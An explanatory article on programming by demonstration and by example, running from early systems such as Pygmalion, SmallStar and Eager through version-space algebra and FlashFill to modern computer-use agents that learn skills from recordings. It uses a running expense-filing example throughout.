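# Teaching agents tasks through demonstrations and worked examples

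## Showing a task instead of describing it

A person who wants a computer to take over a task can describe it in words or show it. They can show it by doing the task once while a system records, by providing a finished sample of the result, or by correcting the system's own attempt. Researchers have built systems that learn in these ways since the 1970s, mostly under the name programming by demonstration, which means creating a reusable program by performing the task while the system records and generalizes the actions. By 2026 the system that learns is often an agent that runs on a language model, and the "program" may be no more than a page of written instructions.

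For example, an employee might file a receipt for a 38-euro taxi ride on 14 March in her company's expense system while an agent records. OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, a help page for one such recording feature, lists filing an expense first among its suggested tasks. The employee clicks "New expense", uploads a file named taxi-14-march.pdf, types the amount and the date, picks "Travel" from the category menu and clicks "Submit". This takes a minute, and the recording contains every click.

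The recording also leaves much unclear. She may file everything under "Travel" because all her costs arise on client visits, or she may have picked it because this receipt came from a taxi firm and would have chosen "Meals" for a lunch. The accounts department may require that pattern of file name, or she may have typed the first thing that came to mind when she saved the scan. She uploaded the receipt before she typed the amount, but the expense system may or may not require that order. The company also requires a manager to approve any expense above 200 euros before it is submitted, but the recording doesn't show this rule because the expense was only 38 euros.

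Replaying the recorded actions exactly would file the same taxi ride a second time. To be useful next month, the agent has to work out which parts of the recording are parameters that should change with each use (at least the file, the amount and the date) and which parts should stay the same. Getting from the case she showed to a rule for cases she did not show is called generalization. Lieberman calls it the central problem of the field in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the 2001 collection *Your Wish Is My Command*. It separates these systems from an ordinary macro recorder, which breaks when a small detail of the context changes.

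### Steps, results and errors

A demonstration is a record of someone carrying out a task, which a system can use to do the task later. It shows the steps. An agent can see from the expense recording that the upload came before the typing, and if the employee had the receipt open on her screen, it can also see where the 38 came from.

An example output is a finished sample of the result a person wants, with or without the input behind it. For instance, one of last month's expense entries shows which fields she fills in and how she writes a date, but not the steps she took. Often the order of those steps doesn't matter, but if the expense system rejects any entry that doesn't start with an upload, the sample doesn't show that. If the receipt is included, a system can also work out that the 38.00 in the entry is the receipt's total and not, say, the fare before the tip, which it couldn't tell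 from the entry alone.

In programming by example, the system creates a program from pairs of inputs and desired outputs, without being shown the steps between. *Demonstrational Interfaces*, Myers's survey chapter in the 1993 book *Watch What I Do*, describes an early case, a text tool called Editing by Example, which compared passages before and after the user edited them and ignored the keystrokes. Writers use the terms inconsistently. In the book's glossary, Myers, Smith and colleagues, who admit that they could not agree on everything, treat "programming by demonstration" and "programming by example" as synonyms and distinguish the two kinds of system as "trace-based" and "input-output". Readers of older papers therefore have to check which kind the writer means.

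A correction is a change a person makes to a system's attempt, which the system uses as evidence of what she wanted. Suppose the agent files a lunch receipt under "Travel" and the employee changes the category to "Meals". Her edit identifies the one field that she considers wrong. A second full demonstration would contain the same information, but mixed in with many steps the agent could already do. It is less clear what the edit implies about the other fields, since she may have left the date alone because it was right or because she did not look at it. Some systems collect corrections without asking for them. Eager, one of the tools in Myers's survey, monitored the user's actions for repetitive work and highlighted where it predicted the user would click next. When the user clicked somewhere else, Eager treated the click as a new example and revised its prediction.

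*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on how robots can infer what people want, treats each piece of evidence, whatever its form, as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the person chooses between two behaviours. In a demonstration, she chooses one path out of all the paths the robot could take, and in a correction, she chooses one nudge out of all those she could have given to the robot's current path. The paper models a person as more likely to choose an option the more she values its outcome relative to the others in the set. The same idea applies to office software. If the category menu had contained only "Travel", the agent would learn nothing from her picking it. To interpret a correction, the agent also needs to know what attempt it corrects, because the attempt determines what she was choosing between.

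### Why examples never settle the rule

Write x for a receipt and y for the entry that the employee made from it. A candidate rule h is anything that turns a receipt into an entry. The rule is consistent with the examples if

h(x) = y for every example (x, y) shown.

If the examples are right, any rule worth considering should pass this test. (If she mistyped 38 as 83, the rule she has in mind fails on her own demonstration.) But far too many rules pass it. Here are three rules for the category field, with what each does on the receipt she filed and on two she has not filed yet.

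| Rule | Taxi, 38 euros (shown) | Lunch, 24 euros | Taxi, 410 euros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "Travel" | Travel | Travel | Travel |
| Category depends on the type of merchant | Travel | Meals | Travel |
| "Travel" up to 200 euros, otherwise stop and ask | Travel | Travel | Stop and ask |

All three agree in the first column, the only one the agent has seen. The recording left four questions open (the category, the file name, the order of steps, and the spending limit). Even if each has only two possible answers, the recording is consistent with 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different procedures.

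If she also files the lunch under "Meals", this second example eliminates the first and third rules. But "under 30 euros means Meals, anything else means Travel" fits both receipts, and so does a rule based on the time of day on the receipt. No finite number of examples can narrow the candidates to a single rule as long as some receipts remain unfiled and nothing restricts the candidates in advance. For any rule h that fits the examples and any receipt x′ that she has not filed, there is another rule h′ that gives a different answer on x′ and agrees with h everywhere else. h′ fits the examples as well as h does. Most rules of this kind are silly, such as one that files everything as usual except for a parking ticket of 9 June, which it files under stationery, but the examples don't rule them out.

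The problem also occurs in much smaller tasks. Myers gives the example of a user who wants an action to toggle a value. If she demonstrates it once, starting with the value on, the demonstration fits "toggle" and "always turn off" equally well. She has to demonstrate it again, starting with the value off.

Every system that generalizes needs assumptions about which of the rules consistent with the examples the person means. Machine learning researchers call such an assumption a bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency itself. Myers and colleagues point out that the two simplest biases are useless. A system that always prefers the most specific rule can handle only the examples it has already seen, such as the taxi receipt of 14 March. One that always prefers the most general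 rule accepts everything that nobody has explicitly ruled out. A workable bias has to be more particular, such as a preference for rules about the type of merchant over rules about the digits of the amount. Some systems keep track of every candidate rule that agrees with the examples so far, a set called the version space, and narrow it as more examples arrive.

A system that runs on a language model also has biases, though nobody wrote them down. Its training text presumably included many expense policies, so it will guess that taxis are travel and lunches are meals, and it will usually be right. *ALLOY* (2025), which presents a system that turns people's demonstrations on the web into reusable workflows, argues that language models can infer goals and constraints from what they observe. That seems fair for goals and constraints that most people share, but a model can't work out from general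 knowledge that one particular company has a limit of 200 euros.

### The agent on the receiving end

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. It works in a loop, which *UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes for one such agent. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot, the instruction and a limited history of its own recent responses. It produces some reasoning and one or more actions, such as clicks or typed text. The computer executes the actions, and the agent receives a new screenshot. The loop stops when the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of steps. A separate program then inspects the state of the computer to decide whether the task succeeded, because the list of actions is not enough to determine this. The design is appealing because it is general. The agent in *Computer-Use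 Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) operated four different applications with the same system prompt and the same set of keyboard and mouse actions.

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. This ability lets a single recording affect what an agent does. In *UI-Mate*'s notation, the agent chooses its response y according to π(y | x, h, o), where x is the instruction for the current task, h is the history and o is the current screenshot. A demonstration adds g, a view of the recorded workflow, so the agent chooses according to π(y | x, h, o, g). Without g, the same model works from the instruction alone.

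Developers also collect demonstrations in bulk to train models, which does change the weights. In April 2026, Meta told staff that it was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes as training data, according to a Reuters story in The Irish Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The aim was to improve the models at things they still did badly, such as choosing from drop-down menus. *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that Meta would pause the program for an unknown period. A developer training on this kind of data wants the patterns that thousands of recordings share, so one employee's file names are noise. Those names may be essential, however, when she is showing an agent how she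 files her receipts. Programming by demonstration deals with cases like hers, where one recording or a handful must specify one person's task.

An agent loses what it learned in context when the context ends, so the result has to be saved somewhere. Many current agents use skills for this. A skill is a saved, editable set of written instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a skill as a folder with at least one text file, which opens with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. The folder can also hold reference material and scripts. According to Agent Skills, the site of an open format for such folders, an agent reads only the names and descriptions when it starts up. When a task matches a description, it reads the full instructions and follows them, running any bundled code it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic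 both offer features that draft a skill from a screen recording. A skill is useful to the employee partly because she can read it. If the draft contains the line "set the category to Travel", she can see which of the rules in the table the agent settled on, and change it before the agent handles a lunch receipt.

### Why people show rather than tell

Despite this ambiguity, showing a task can make sense, partly because writing it down is more work than it looks. The routine jobs that people would like to hand over depend on their own folders, templates and naming habits, and *UI-Mate* points out that putting every such choice into a prompt can take as much effort as doing the job by hand. People therefore write short instructions, and the agent fills the gaps differently from one run to the next. Showing a task also lets people work with a concrete case. Myers argues that most people handle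 specific examples much better than abstract ideas and make fewer mistakes when they work through a problem on an example. For instance, an employee can name a file even if she has never formulated a rule for naming files.

Showing a task is not always better than describing it. Someone who knows the word "toggle" will finish faster by choosing it from a menu than by giving two demonstrations. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) found that demonstrations with actions grouped under named stages raised an agent's success rate on vaguely worded requests but not on precise ones.

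A recording can capture steps that a person cannot explain, but it does not capture why she takes them. McDaniel, in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, observes that people who demonstrate a behaviour always rely on variables in their heads, and that they often either overlook these variables or assume that their state is obvious. The spending limit is one such variable. The employee checks the amount against it so automatically that she would not think to mention it, and when the receipt is for 38 euros, nothing on the screen shows the check. The companies that sell recording features seem to know this, because they also ask users to add information in words. Anthropic advises people to talk while they record and explain why they skip a step, and OpenAI tells them to add to the finished skill the preferences that the recording could not show.

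## Early programming by demonstration: from recorded actions to general programs

The simplest way for a computer to use a demonstration is to store the actions and repeat them, which is what a macro recorder does. The user starts the recorder, performs the task and stops the recorder, and can then run the whole sequence with one command. This works well in text editors. Myers points out that a user of Emacs, an editor with a built-in recorder, needs to learn only three new commands (start, stop and run), because the rest of the macro consists of commands she already uses.

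The same method breaks easily on a screen full of icons and windows. In his introduction to *Watch What I Do*, Cypher calls macro recorders "too literal". He describes a user who backs up a document named "May Advertisement" by dragging its icon onto the icon of a disk. The recorder stores a drag from screen location (161, 90) to (209, 201). If the icons have moved by the time the user runs the macro, the same drag can drop a document named "Phone Numbers" into a folder named "Price List". Another macro copies cells A1 to A15 of a spreadsheet, which hold the month's sales for each employee. When the department hires someone, the figures fill sixteen cells and the macro misses the last one.

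The two macros fail for different reasons. The first stores a screen position but not the fact that an icon was there. The second correctly stores cells, but it stores a fixed range when the user wanted everyone's sales. Commercial recorders partly fixed the first fault. In QuicKeys 2, a Macintosh recorder from 1987, users could edit a macro so that it chose a menu item by name instead of location, according to Maulsby and Turransky's *A Programming by Demonstration Chronology*. The second fault is the problem of generalization, which better recording alone does not solve.

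*Programming by Example* (Halbert, 1984) explains why text editors and typed commands largely avoid the problem. When a user types "delete *.BAS" to remove her BASIC programs, the command contains her rule, so a recorder that copies the command also copies the rule. On a graphical desktop, she looks through a list containing A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, selects the first and third files, and deletes them. The recorder can copy her selections but not the rule she used to make them, because the selections fit "*.BAS" as well as "A*.BAS" and "A*.*".

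### Pygmalion: recording references to cells

The first system for programming by demonstration was Pygmalion (Smith, 1975), a visual programming system for a computer with a graphics display. The user programmed by moving actual numbers between icons on the screen while the system recorded her actions. If she moved a 5 from one cell to another, Pygmalion recorded references to the two cells and ignored the 5, so the program worked for whatever number the first cell held next time. This convention removed one source of ambiguity, but, as Halbert notes, when a program had to choose between cells, the user also had to record an explicit computation to make the choice.

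Pygmalion did not infer branches either, so the user had to foresee where the program might take different paths and insert an if-then-else operator there during the demonstration. She did not have to demonstrate both paths at once. When a later run reached a path she had not shown, the system stopped and returned control to her so she could demonstrate the missing part on the current case.

### The data description problem

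Pygmalion's convention does not carry over to ordinary office work, where people sometimes care about the container and sometimes about its contents. A user who prints a document from a folder may want that same document every time, or she may want whatever the folder holds. Suppose the employee from the expense example keeps her scanned receipts in a folder. On the day she records the task, taxi-14-march.pdf is both the first file in the list and the newest. A month later, the folder lists lunch-3-april.pdf, taxi-14-march.pdf and train-9-april.pdf, in that order, and train-9-april.pdf is the newest.

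| What her click meant | What the program uploads a month later |
| --- | --- |
| This file | taxi-14-march.pdf, a second time |
| The first file in the folder | lunch-3-april.pdf |
| The newest file in the folder | train-9-april.pdf |
| Whichever file she chooses at the time | The program stops and asks her |

Halbert called the missing information a data description, a rule for finding the right object when the program runs. It is a function d that takes the state s of the desktop at that moment and returns an object d(s). On the day of the recording, the first three readings in the table all return the taxi receipt.

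Halbert built SmallStar around this idea, as a simulation of the Xerox Star, an early office computer with icons, folders and a mouse. As the user recorded a task, SmallStar displayed the steps in an English-like script and created a data description for every object she used. Halbert explains in *SmallStar* that the system always assumed the user had chosen an icon for its name. If the assumption was wrong, she selected the object in the script and opened a form that offered other descriptions. She could describe a document in a folder by its name, by a pattern such as "Chapter*", or by its position (first or last). She could also choose "any" or have the program prompt her to pick a document when it ran. An earlier version had required her to choose the description during the recording, which Halbert found distracting and intrusive.

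SmallStar also treated two uses of the same object as connected, so correcting one description corrected both. This was usually right, but Halbert describes a user who wants to print two documents on two printers and records the task on a day when one printer is broken. Her recording sends both documents to the same printer, and she has to split the description in two afterwards.

Users also added loops and conditions by editing the recorded program. To empty a folder, the user recorded herself moving one document out of it, changed that document's description to "any", and wrapped the step in a "repeat" command. In one of Halbert's examples of a condition, an office ships parcels by fourth-class mail unless they weigh less than a pound. The user recorded the change to first class as if it always applied, then put it inside an "if" that tested the weight field. The employee could handle her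 company's spending limit in much the same way, by recording an ordinary expense and adding a test of the amount before the "Submit" step, but she would still have to remember that the limit exists.

Halbert tried SmallStar with five Xerox employees who used the Star in their daily work. He spent one to two hours with each, walked them through prepared examples, and asked them to program a task of their own. Most understood the ideas without much trouble, and all said they would use the feature if the real Star had it. One wanted to select the two newest documents in a folder, but the form had no such option. Halbert called the sessions trials rather than experiments because they were not rigorous, and he reported that all five people had some programming experience, although for one it amounted to exercises in a book about commanding a robot. The work is therefore weaker evidence than Myers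 suggested when he later cited it to show that people who were not programmers could write moderately complex programs.

### Eager: finding the loop without being told

SmallStar left the generalizing to the user, but Cypher's Eager did it automatically. Eager ran in the background on a Macintosh, without prompting the user with questions or needing a signal that an example had begun. Cypher (1991), in *Eager*, describes how it worked in HyperCard, an Apple program for building small applications out of stacks of cards.

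Suppose a user has messages on separate cards and is making a numbered list of their subjects. She copies the subject of the first message, goes to the list, types "1." and pastes, then goes to the second message and copies its subject. After each action, Eager searches the history for a similar earlier one. Two actions are similar if they apply the same type of command to objects that fit a regular pattern, such as Tuesday and Wednesday or button 6 and button 7. In Cypher's example, the first copy took words 2 to 3 of a line and the second took words 2 to 5. HyperCard also reported that the lines had three and five words, so Eager could describe both selections as "the second word to the last".

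Eager then treats the second copy as the start of a loop's second round, and everything from the first copy up to that point as the first round. It compares each new action with its counterpart in the first round, so it matches "2." with "1." and finds consecutive numbers. If every pair fits some pattern, an icon appears and Eager starts to highlight in green the menu item, button or text that it predicts she will choose next. She can check the predictions as she keeps working. When she trusts them, she clicks the icon, and Eager writes a program in HyperCard's scripting language that finishes the list.

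Eager's matching had to allow for users being somewhat imprecise. It accepted 50, 72, 91 as the sequence 20i + 30 (50, 70, 90) because each number was within 2 of the predicted value. It also treated different routes through the stack as equivalent if they ended at the same card. But most systems of the time required a perfect demonstration, as Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby report in *Characterizing PBD Systems*.

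To see how newcomers would react, Cypher gave seven people three repetitive tasks each and told them nothing about Eager. They did the task correctly in HyperCard in 17 of the 21 cases, and Eager found the pattern in all 17, even when someone switched from the "Next" button to the "Last" command halfway through. Three people clicked the icon as soon as it appeared. Three more did several more steps by hand first, and one of the comments Cypher recorded was "It's almost as if it's suspecting what I want to do". The seventh person did everything by hand.

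All the participants were uncomfortable giving up control when Eager took over. Cypher therefore made Eager save a copy of any stack before changing it, and added a mode in which it paused for confirmation before each action. Because Eager had sometimes appeared after trivial patterns, he also made it wait for two complete rounds of the pattern, or three if the pattern was very simple.

The study supports the claim that people can understand Eager without instruction, but it provides little evidence of how useful Eager would be. Cypher chose repetitive tasks and left it to a later field study to find out how often people's own work contains loops that Eager could finish. The study also revealed a problem with the design. The green highlights were supposed to let users check the program before they ran it, but the three people who clicked immediately ran it without checking.

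Eager's highlights showed only the next action, so even a careful user could not check where the loop would stop. Cypher imagines someone who expects a system to delete the documents in one folder and watches it go on to delete every document on the disk. Eager therefore stopped at the end of the smallest structure that contained the items, such as the current stack. It also did not attempt conditions, loops inside loops, or tasks with a step that required the user's judgment, such as deleting the names of people who are no longer friends.

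### Peridot and Metamouse: guessing and asking

Eager checked its guesses against what the user did next, but other systems asked the user directly. Myers's Peridot, from the mid-1980s, let designers create menus, scroll bars and other parts of a user interface by drawing them. Each of its roughly 50 hand-written rules tested for a relationship in the drawing, such as one rectangle sitting roughly in the middle of another. When a rule found a match, Peridot asked the designer in English whether the relationship should always hold. After the designer had placed two items of a list in a menu, Peridot guessed that the rest of the list belonged there too. Myers reports a test with five programmers and five non-programmers. After about an hour and a half of instruction, each could make a custom menu in about 15 minutes, whereas experienced programmers needed between one and eight hours to code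 one. He also writes that users did not seem to mind the occasional wrong guess. That may not mean the wrong guesses were harmless, because people tended to answer yes to every question, assuming that the computer knew what it was doing.

Maulsby's Metamouse, from the late 1980s, learned repetitive edits in a simple drawing program. It assumed that the purpose of every action was to make objects touch in a particular way. If the user dragged a line until it met both top corners of a box, Metamouse had to decide which of the resulting contacts the user intended. Cypher and colleagues describe how it ranked contacts by precision, assuming that a corner is less likely to meet another corner by accident than to meet some point along an edge. It also preferred contacts that the action had caused to those that already existed. When it later could not achieve a contact, for instance because no box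 of the right size was left, it reported this and asked the user for a new action, which became the other branch of a condition. Metamouse could therefore learn conditions, which Eager could not, but the user had to announce when an example started, answer questions about it and approve or reject each action the system took.

### Should the system guess?

Myers distinguishes systems that infer from those that don't by whether they can propose a wrong action when the user has made no mistake. Without inference, a system does the right thing as long as the user has specified everything correctly and the software has no bugs. Pygmalion and SmallStar don't infer, and neither does Topaz, which Myers built in 1998 to record scripts in a drawing editor. In Topaz, the user clicks on an object in the recorded script and uses a dialogue box to choose what should replace it in future runs, such as whatever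 the user has selected at the time or the result of an earlier command. Topaz makes one assumption by itself, which is almost never wrong, that if a script creates an object and then changes it, future runs should change the newly created object.

The main reason to avoid inference is to keep users in control. Ben Shneiderman, who coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people act on visible objects, argued at a 1991 panel that when a computer makes complex inferences, users lose control and its behaviour becomes less predictable. Myers concedes several related drawbacks. The system has to show its guesses, because a wrong guess that nobody notices becomes part of the program, but these displays interrupt the user's work. The user also needs a way to undo the effects of a wrong guess, which makes the software harder to build.

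Myers still favours inference in many cases. He argues mainly that applications have become so complicated that no user can specify completely what she wants, so the system has to infer what she leaves out. Inference can also save her steps, as when a drawing program detects that she is spacing objects evenly and places the rest. Without inference, she has to work out how to get the effect she wants, often through special features such as a search for objects by their properties. Myers replies to Shneiderman that good feedback can deal with the loss of control.

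In practice the two camps are closer than the dispute suggests. SmallStar's assumption that people choose icons by name is itself a guess, and Halbert says he often expected it to be wrong. He rejected systems that tried to infer the user's reasons from her examples, because several rules could still fit, as with the BASIC files. Instead, he showed her a simple default and made it easy to change, which works only if she can say what her rule is. Eager required less of her, because a user who could not state her rule might still notice that the wrong button had turned green.

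Cypher and colleagues concluded that people could instruct inferring systems easily but had limited control over the result, while the other systems gave them control but demanded more knowledge, planning and effort. Later systems tended to infer more. Myers and McDaniel, who by then had built more than a dozen demonstrational systems, subtitled their chapter in the 2001 collection *Your Wish Is My Command* "Sometimes You Need a Little Intelligence, Sometimes You Need a Lot". Their tool for building games, Gamut, refined a behaviour with each new example. If a new example omitted steps from earlier ones, Gamut made those steps conditional and tried to learn when they applied. Users could also press a "Stop That" button to show when something should not happen.

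### Limits the researchers named

In 1993, Myers knew of no large-scale commercial use of these techniques. Smith wrote that year that icons, which Pygmalion had introduced along with programming by demonstration, were widely accepted, but that programming by demonstration was "still waiting for a practical system to show its validity". Nearly all the systems ran in environments that their designers had built or chosen for them. Halbert wrote a simplified copy of the Star because modifying the real one was impractical. Eager was an exception, since it handled almost all the commands of HyperCard, a commercial product. But it needed HyperCard to report, for example, that the user had clicked the button named "Phone", where an ordinary recorder would have received a click at (28, 142). Eager also had built-in knowledge of how cards and stacks were related. Alan Kay, whose research group Smith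 had belonged to, thought that narrow settings were unavoidable for the time being. In his foreword to *Watch What I Do*, he argues that people have such a wide range of intentions that a system can recognize only the simplest unless it severely restricts the context.

Users also had trouble seeing the programs they had made, and Cypher and colleagues describe the field as rather weak in this respect. Pygmalion replayed a program as a movie, Eager showed one predicted step at a time, and Peridot kept no visible version of its code. Displaying the code would not have helped much, since a person who could read it might have been able to write it. Pursuit, a 1993 system for managing files, offered a promising alternative by drawing each program as a comic strip, with pictures of the files before and after every operation. In user studies, non-programmers created correct programs more easily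 with the pictures than with an equivalent text version.

Wrong guesses took time to repair, and Myers warned that even an occasional error could make people unwilling to use a system that made them more productive overall. He took some comfort from spreadsheets, which people keep using even though the formulas they write often contain errors. But a spreadsheet user who suspects an error can click on the cell and read the formula, and Peridot offered nothing comparable.

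## Inferring a rule from input and output examples

Eager and Peridot looked for a rule that fitted what the user had done and proposed it to her. A more systematic approach is to start with a fixed set of possible rules and discard those that don't fit as examples arrive. The system can then tell whether only one rule in the set still fits. If several do, it can look for a case that would decide between them.

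### The version space

Write H for the set of rules under consideration and D for the examples, each a pair (i, o) of an input and the output the user wants. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, define the version space as the rules in H that are consistent with every example:

VS(H, D) = {h ∈ H : h(i) = o for every (i, o) in D}

A new example can shrink this set or leave it as it was, but it can never bring a rule back.

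Suppose a user has a column of full names and wants the surnames in the next column. She types "Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace". Let H contain just five rules, which give these outputs for "Ada Lovelace" and three other names.

| Rule | Ada Lovelace | Mary Ann Evans | Christopher Lee | Grace Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last word | Lovelace | Evans | Lee | Hopper |
| Second word | Lovelace | Ann | Lee | Hopper |
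| Everything after the first space | Lovelace | Ann Evans | Lee | Hopper |
| Everything from the fifth character | Lovelace | Ann Evans, with a space in front | stopher Lee | e Hopper |
| Longest word | Lovelace | Evans | Christopher | Hopper |

All five rules fit the first example. If she adds "Evans" for "Mary Ann Evans", only two still fit (last word and longest word). Adding "Lee" for "Christopher Lee" then rules out the longest word, leaving only the last word. If her second example had been "Hopper" for "Grace Hopper", four rules would still have fit, because that name differs from "Ada Lovelace" only in the length of its parts. So the number of examples is a poor guide to how far they narrow down the rule. A teacher who knew the five rules would start with "Mary Ann Evans", but a user filling in a spreadsheet usually types whatever comes in the next row.

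The version space can also become empty. If the user then types "van Beethoven" for "Ludwig van Beethoven", the last remaining rule fails. "Everything after the first space" would give the right answer, but the Mary Ann Evans example has already ruled it out. An empty version space means either that the user made a mistake or that H does not contain the rule she has in mind. The choice of H is a bias in Mitchell's sense. A smaller H lets the user give fewer examples but leaves out more of the rules people want.

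### Storing a billion rules

Five rules fit in a table, but a useful system has to consider far more rules than it could list. Lau and colleagues solved this problem with version space algebra, which builds large version spaces out of small ones.

Suppose a user of a text editor moves the cursor from row 5, column 1 to row 6, column 1. She may have meant "row 6" or "the next row", and "column 1" or "the same column", which makes 2 × 2 = 4 possible rules for the whole move. Any row rule that fits the examples can be combined with any column rule that fits them, so the system can store two short lists and combine them when it makes a prediction. Lau and colleagues call this an independent join. The storage needed is the sum of the storage for each part, while the number of rules represented is the product of the number for each part. With three parts and 1,000 fitting rules for each, the system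 stores 3,000 rules and represents a billion combinations.

The algebra has two more operations. A union allows alternative kinds of rule, such as finding a place by row and column or by searching for text. A transform adapts a general kind of rule to a specific use, so that "add a constant to a number" becomes "move down that many rows".

The saving from a join depends on the parts being independent, and sometimes they aren't. For example, a paste makes no sense if nothing has been cut or copied. The designer must then either store the valid combinations one by one, which can take a lot of memory, or allow some impossible ones.

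Some lists of candidates are too long to store even in parts, but they can be stored compactly because the candidates are ordered. Suppose the user moves the cursor to just before the HTML comment "<!-- draft -->". She may have been looking for "<", "<!", "<!--" or any longer piece of the text that follows. Since each candidate is the beginning of the next, the system only has to store the shortest and the longest that are still possible. If she passed a "<b>" on the way, she can't have been looking for "<", so the shortest becomes "<!". If the next comment she moves to begins "<!-- old", the longest shrinks to the opening text that the two comments share. Mitchell's original version spaces used similar boundaries but covered only rules with a yes-or-no answer. Lau and colleagues extended the idea to rules with any kind of output.

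### SMARTedit: version spaces for recorded edits

Lau and colleagues built SMARTedit, a text editor that uses this algebra to learn repetitive edits from a demonstration. It compares the state of the editor (the text, cursor, clipboard and selection) before and after each action and treats the two states as an input and an output. It ignores individual keystrokes, so the learned program is the same if the user overshoots with the cursor and comes back, or corrects a typing error. The version space for a whole program is a join of the version spaces for its steps.

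In one example, a user wants to delete every comment from an HTML file. She presses a button to record, moves the cursor to the first comment, deletes it and stops the recording. The candidates for her first step include going to a fixed row and column, going forward by 42 characters, going to the end of the word "sample" and going to the point just before "<!--". To predict what she will do at the next comment, SMARTedit runs the surviving rules on the current text and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to the same result:

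P(o) = sum of P(h) over all h in the version space with h(i) = o

The designers set the starting probabilities by hand. They considered text searches more likely than row and column positions, and search strings of five characters the most likely of all. The word "sample" preceded the first comment, so SMARTedit rated "ample", with five characters, more likely than "<!--", with four. It wrongly moved the cursor to the end of "example" in the next paragraph, with a probability of 36 per cent. The user pressed "Try another guess", and the second guess, at 26 per cent, was right. By accepting it she supplied a second example, which eliminated "ample" and all the row and column rules. At the third comment, SMARTedit gave the correct position a probability of 93 per cent.

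The paper tests SMARTedit on 30 editing tasks and counts how many repetitions it needed to see before its program handled all the rest correctly. Nine tasks took one demonstration, nine took two, and the other twelve took between three and nineteen. These results somewhat overstate the system's performance, because one of its designers gave the demonstrations and a few of the harder tasks had little work left to automate. In one of those tasks, SMARTedit needed six of the seven repetitions.

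The task that took nineteen examples involved reformatting an array of numbers. After two demonstrations, the program worked on every item until the nineteenth, which ran across a line break. Two rules that had produced the same result on every earlier item produced different results on this one, and the wrong rule had the higher probability. If the user had demonstrated that item early, three demonstrations would have been enough.

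Six computer science students also tried SMARTedit on seven tasks. They did not want to demonstrate more than one or two repetitions. For these beginners, SMARTedit started to save time at about 15 repetitions, compared with five for two of its designers. The last task required a loop inside a loop, and only one student completed it as intended. The others assumed that SMARTedit would learn when to leave the inner loop, but it couldn't.

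Students had to press a button before and after each repetition. Lau and colleagues also tried a version that monitored actions continuously, as Eager did. Any action might then start a loop, so the number of version spaces for single actions grew with the cube of the length of the recording. They found this version less useful.

### FlashFill: only the finished text

SMARTedit still needed a recording of the steps. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, used examples of the input and output instead. He had studied Excel help forums, where people mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples, and an expert replied with a program. In one exchange, the expert's first two programs each failed on a later row, and only the third satisfied the user. Gulwani built a prototype Excel add-in to replace the expert, and Microsoft shipped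 the technique in Excel 2013 as FlashFill.

The programs it considers are written in a small language for manipulating text. A program can write constant text, copy pieces of the input, join pieces together, and use loops and conditions. It can define where a copied piece starts and ends by counting characters or by the patterns on either side of each position, such as "where the last run of letters begins". Gulwani left out many features of ordinary pattern languages so that the search would be fast.

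FlashFill's language determines which mistakes are possible. It can express four of the five surname rules, but not "longest word", because it has no way to compare lengths. The Mary Ann Evans example would therefore eliminate all the wrong rules in the table. But the language can also express wrong rules that the table leaves out, such as "always write Lovelace" and "write Love, then copy the last four letters", which both fit the first example.

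FlashFill starts by finding every program that fits one example. "Lovelace" has eight letters, so there are nine points at which a piece could start or end, counting both ends of the word. FlashFill draws an arrow from each point to every later one, making 36 arrows, and labels each arrow with all the ways of producing the text it spans. Each of the 2⁷ = 128 paths from the first point to the last is a way of building the word. A path represents many programs because there are many ways to produce the text along its arrows. The graph grows with the square of the output's length, while the number of programs grows exponentially. For a copied piece, FlashFill also keeps the possible start and end positions in separate lists, as in Lau's joins.

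FlashFill builds such a graph for each example and then intersects them:

VS(H, D₁ ∪ D₂) = VS(H, D₁) ∩ VS(H, D₂)

It does this directly on the graphs, without listing the programs. "Write Lovelace" is in the first graph but not in the one for "Evans", so it is dropped. "Copy the last word" is in both, so it is kept.

If no program without conditions fits all the examples, FlashFill sorts them into groups that can share a program and looks for a condition on the input that separates the groups. For example, it could put "van Beethoven" in a group of its own and learn to copy everything after the first space if the name contains a space followed by a lower-case letter, and the last word otherwise. FlashFill tries to keep the number of groups small, because a program with a separate branch for every example wouldn't generalize to new inputs. If it can't find a condition for a group with only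 one example, it tries leaving that example out and asks the user whether it contains a mistake. In one session, this exposed a "Kimberley" that should have been "Kimberly".

Gulwani reports that FlashFill averaged less than a tenth of a second per problem on more than 100 problems from help forums and the Excel team, and never needed more than four rounds of examples. Most of the problems it couldn't express, such as finding the day of the week for a date, required knowing what the text meant.

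A program can give the right output for every row the user has without following the rule the user meant. One of Gulwani's colleagues had a list of web pages with their visitor numbers and wanted to keep the numbers only for pages in a directory called "pictures". FlashFill produced the right column, but Gulwani found that its program tested whether the address contained six slashes, which happened to be true of all the picture pages and no others. The colleague's total was unaffected, but a picture stored one folder higher would have counted as zero.

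### Ranking the rules that survive

Waiting until the examples have eliminated every wrong rule is rarely practical. Lau and colleagues quote a standard result from learning theory on how many examples m are enough when they come at random from the inputs the rule will have to handle:

m > (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every surviving rule is wrong on at most a share ε of the inputs. If ε is 10 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, the five surname rules call for 47 examples, and a set of 10²⁰ rules calls for 491. The number grows slowly with the size of the set, but even 47 is far too many for users like SMARTedit's, who balked at the third demonstration. The bound holds even if the system picks the worst surviving rule. A system that usually picks a good one can work with far fewer examples, so after one example its accuracy depends almost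 entirely on how it ranks the surviving rules.

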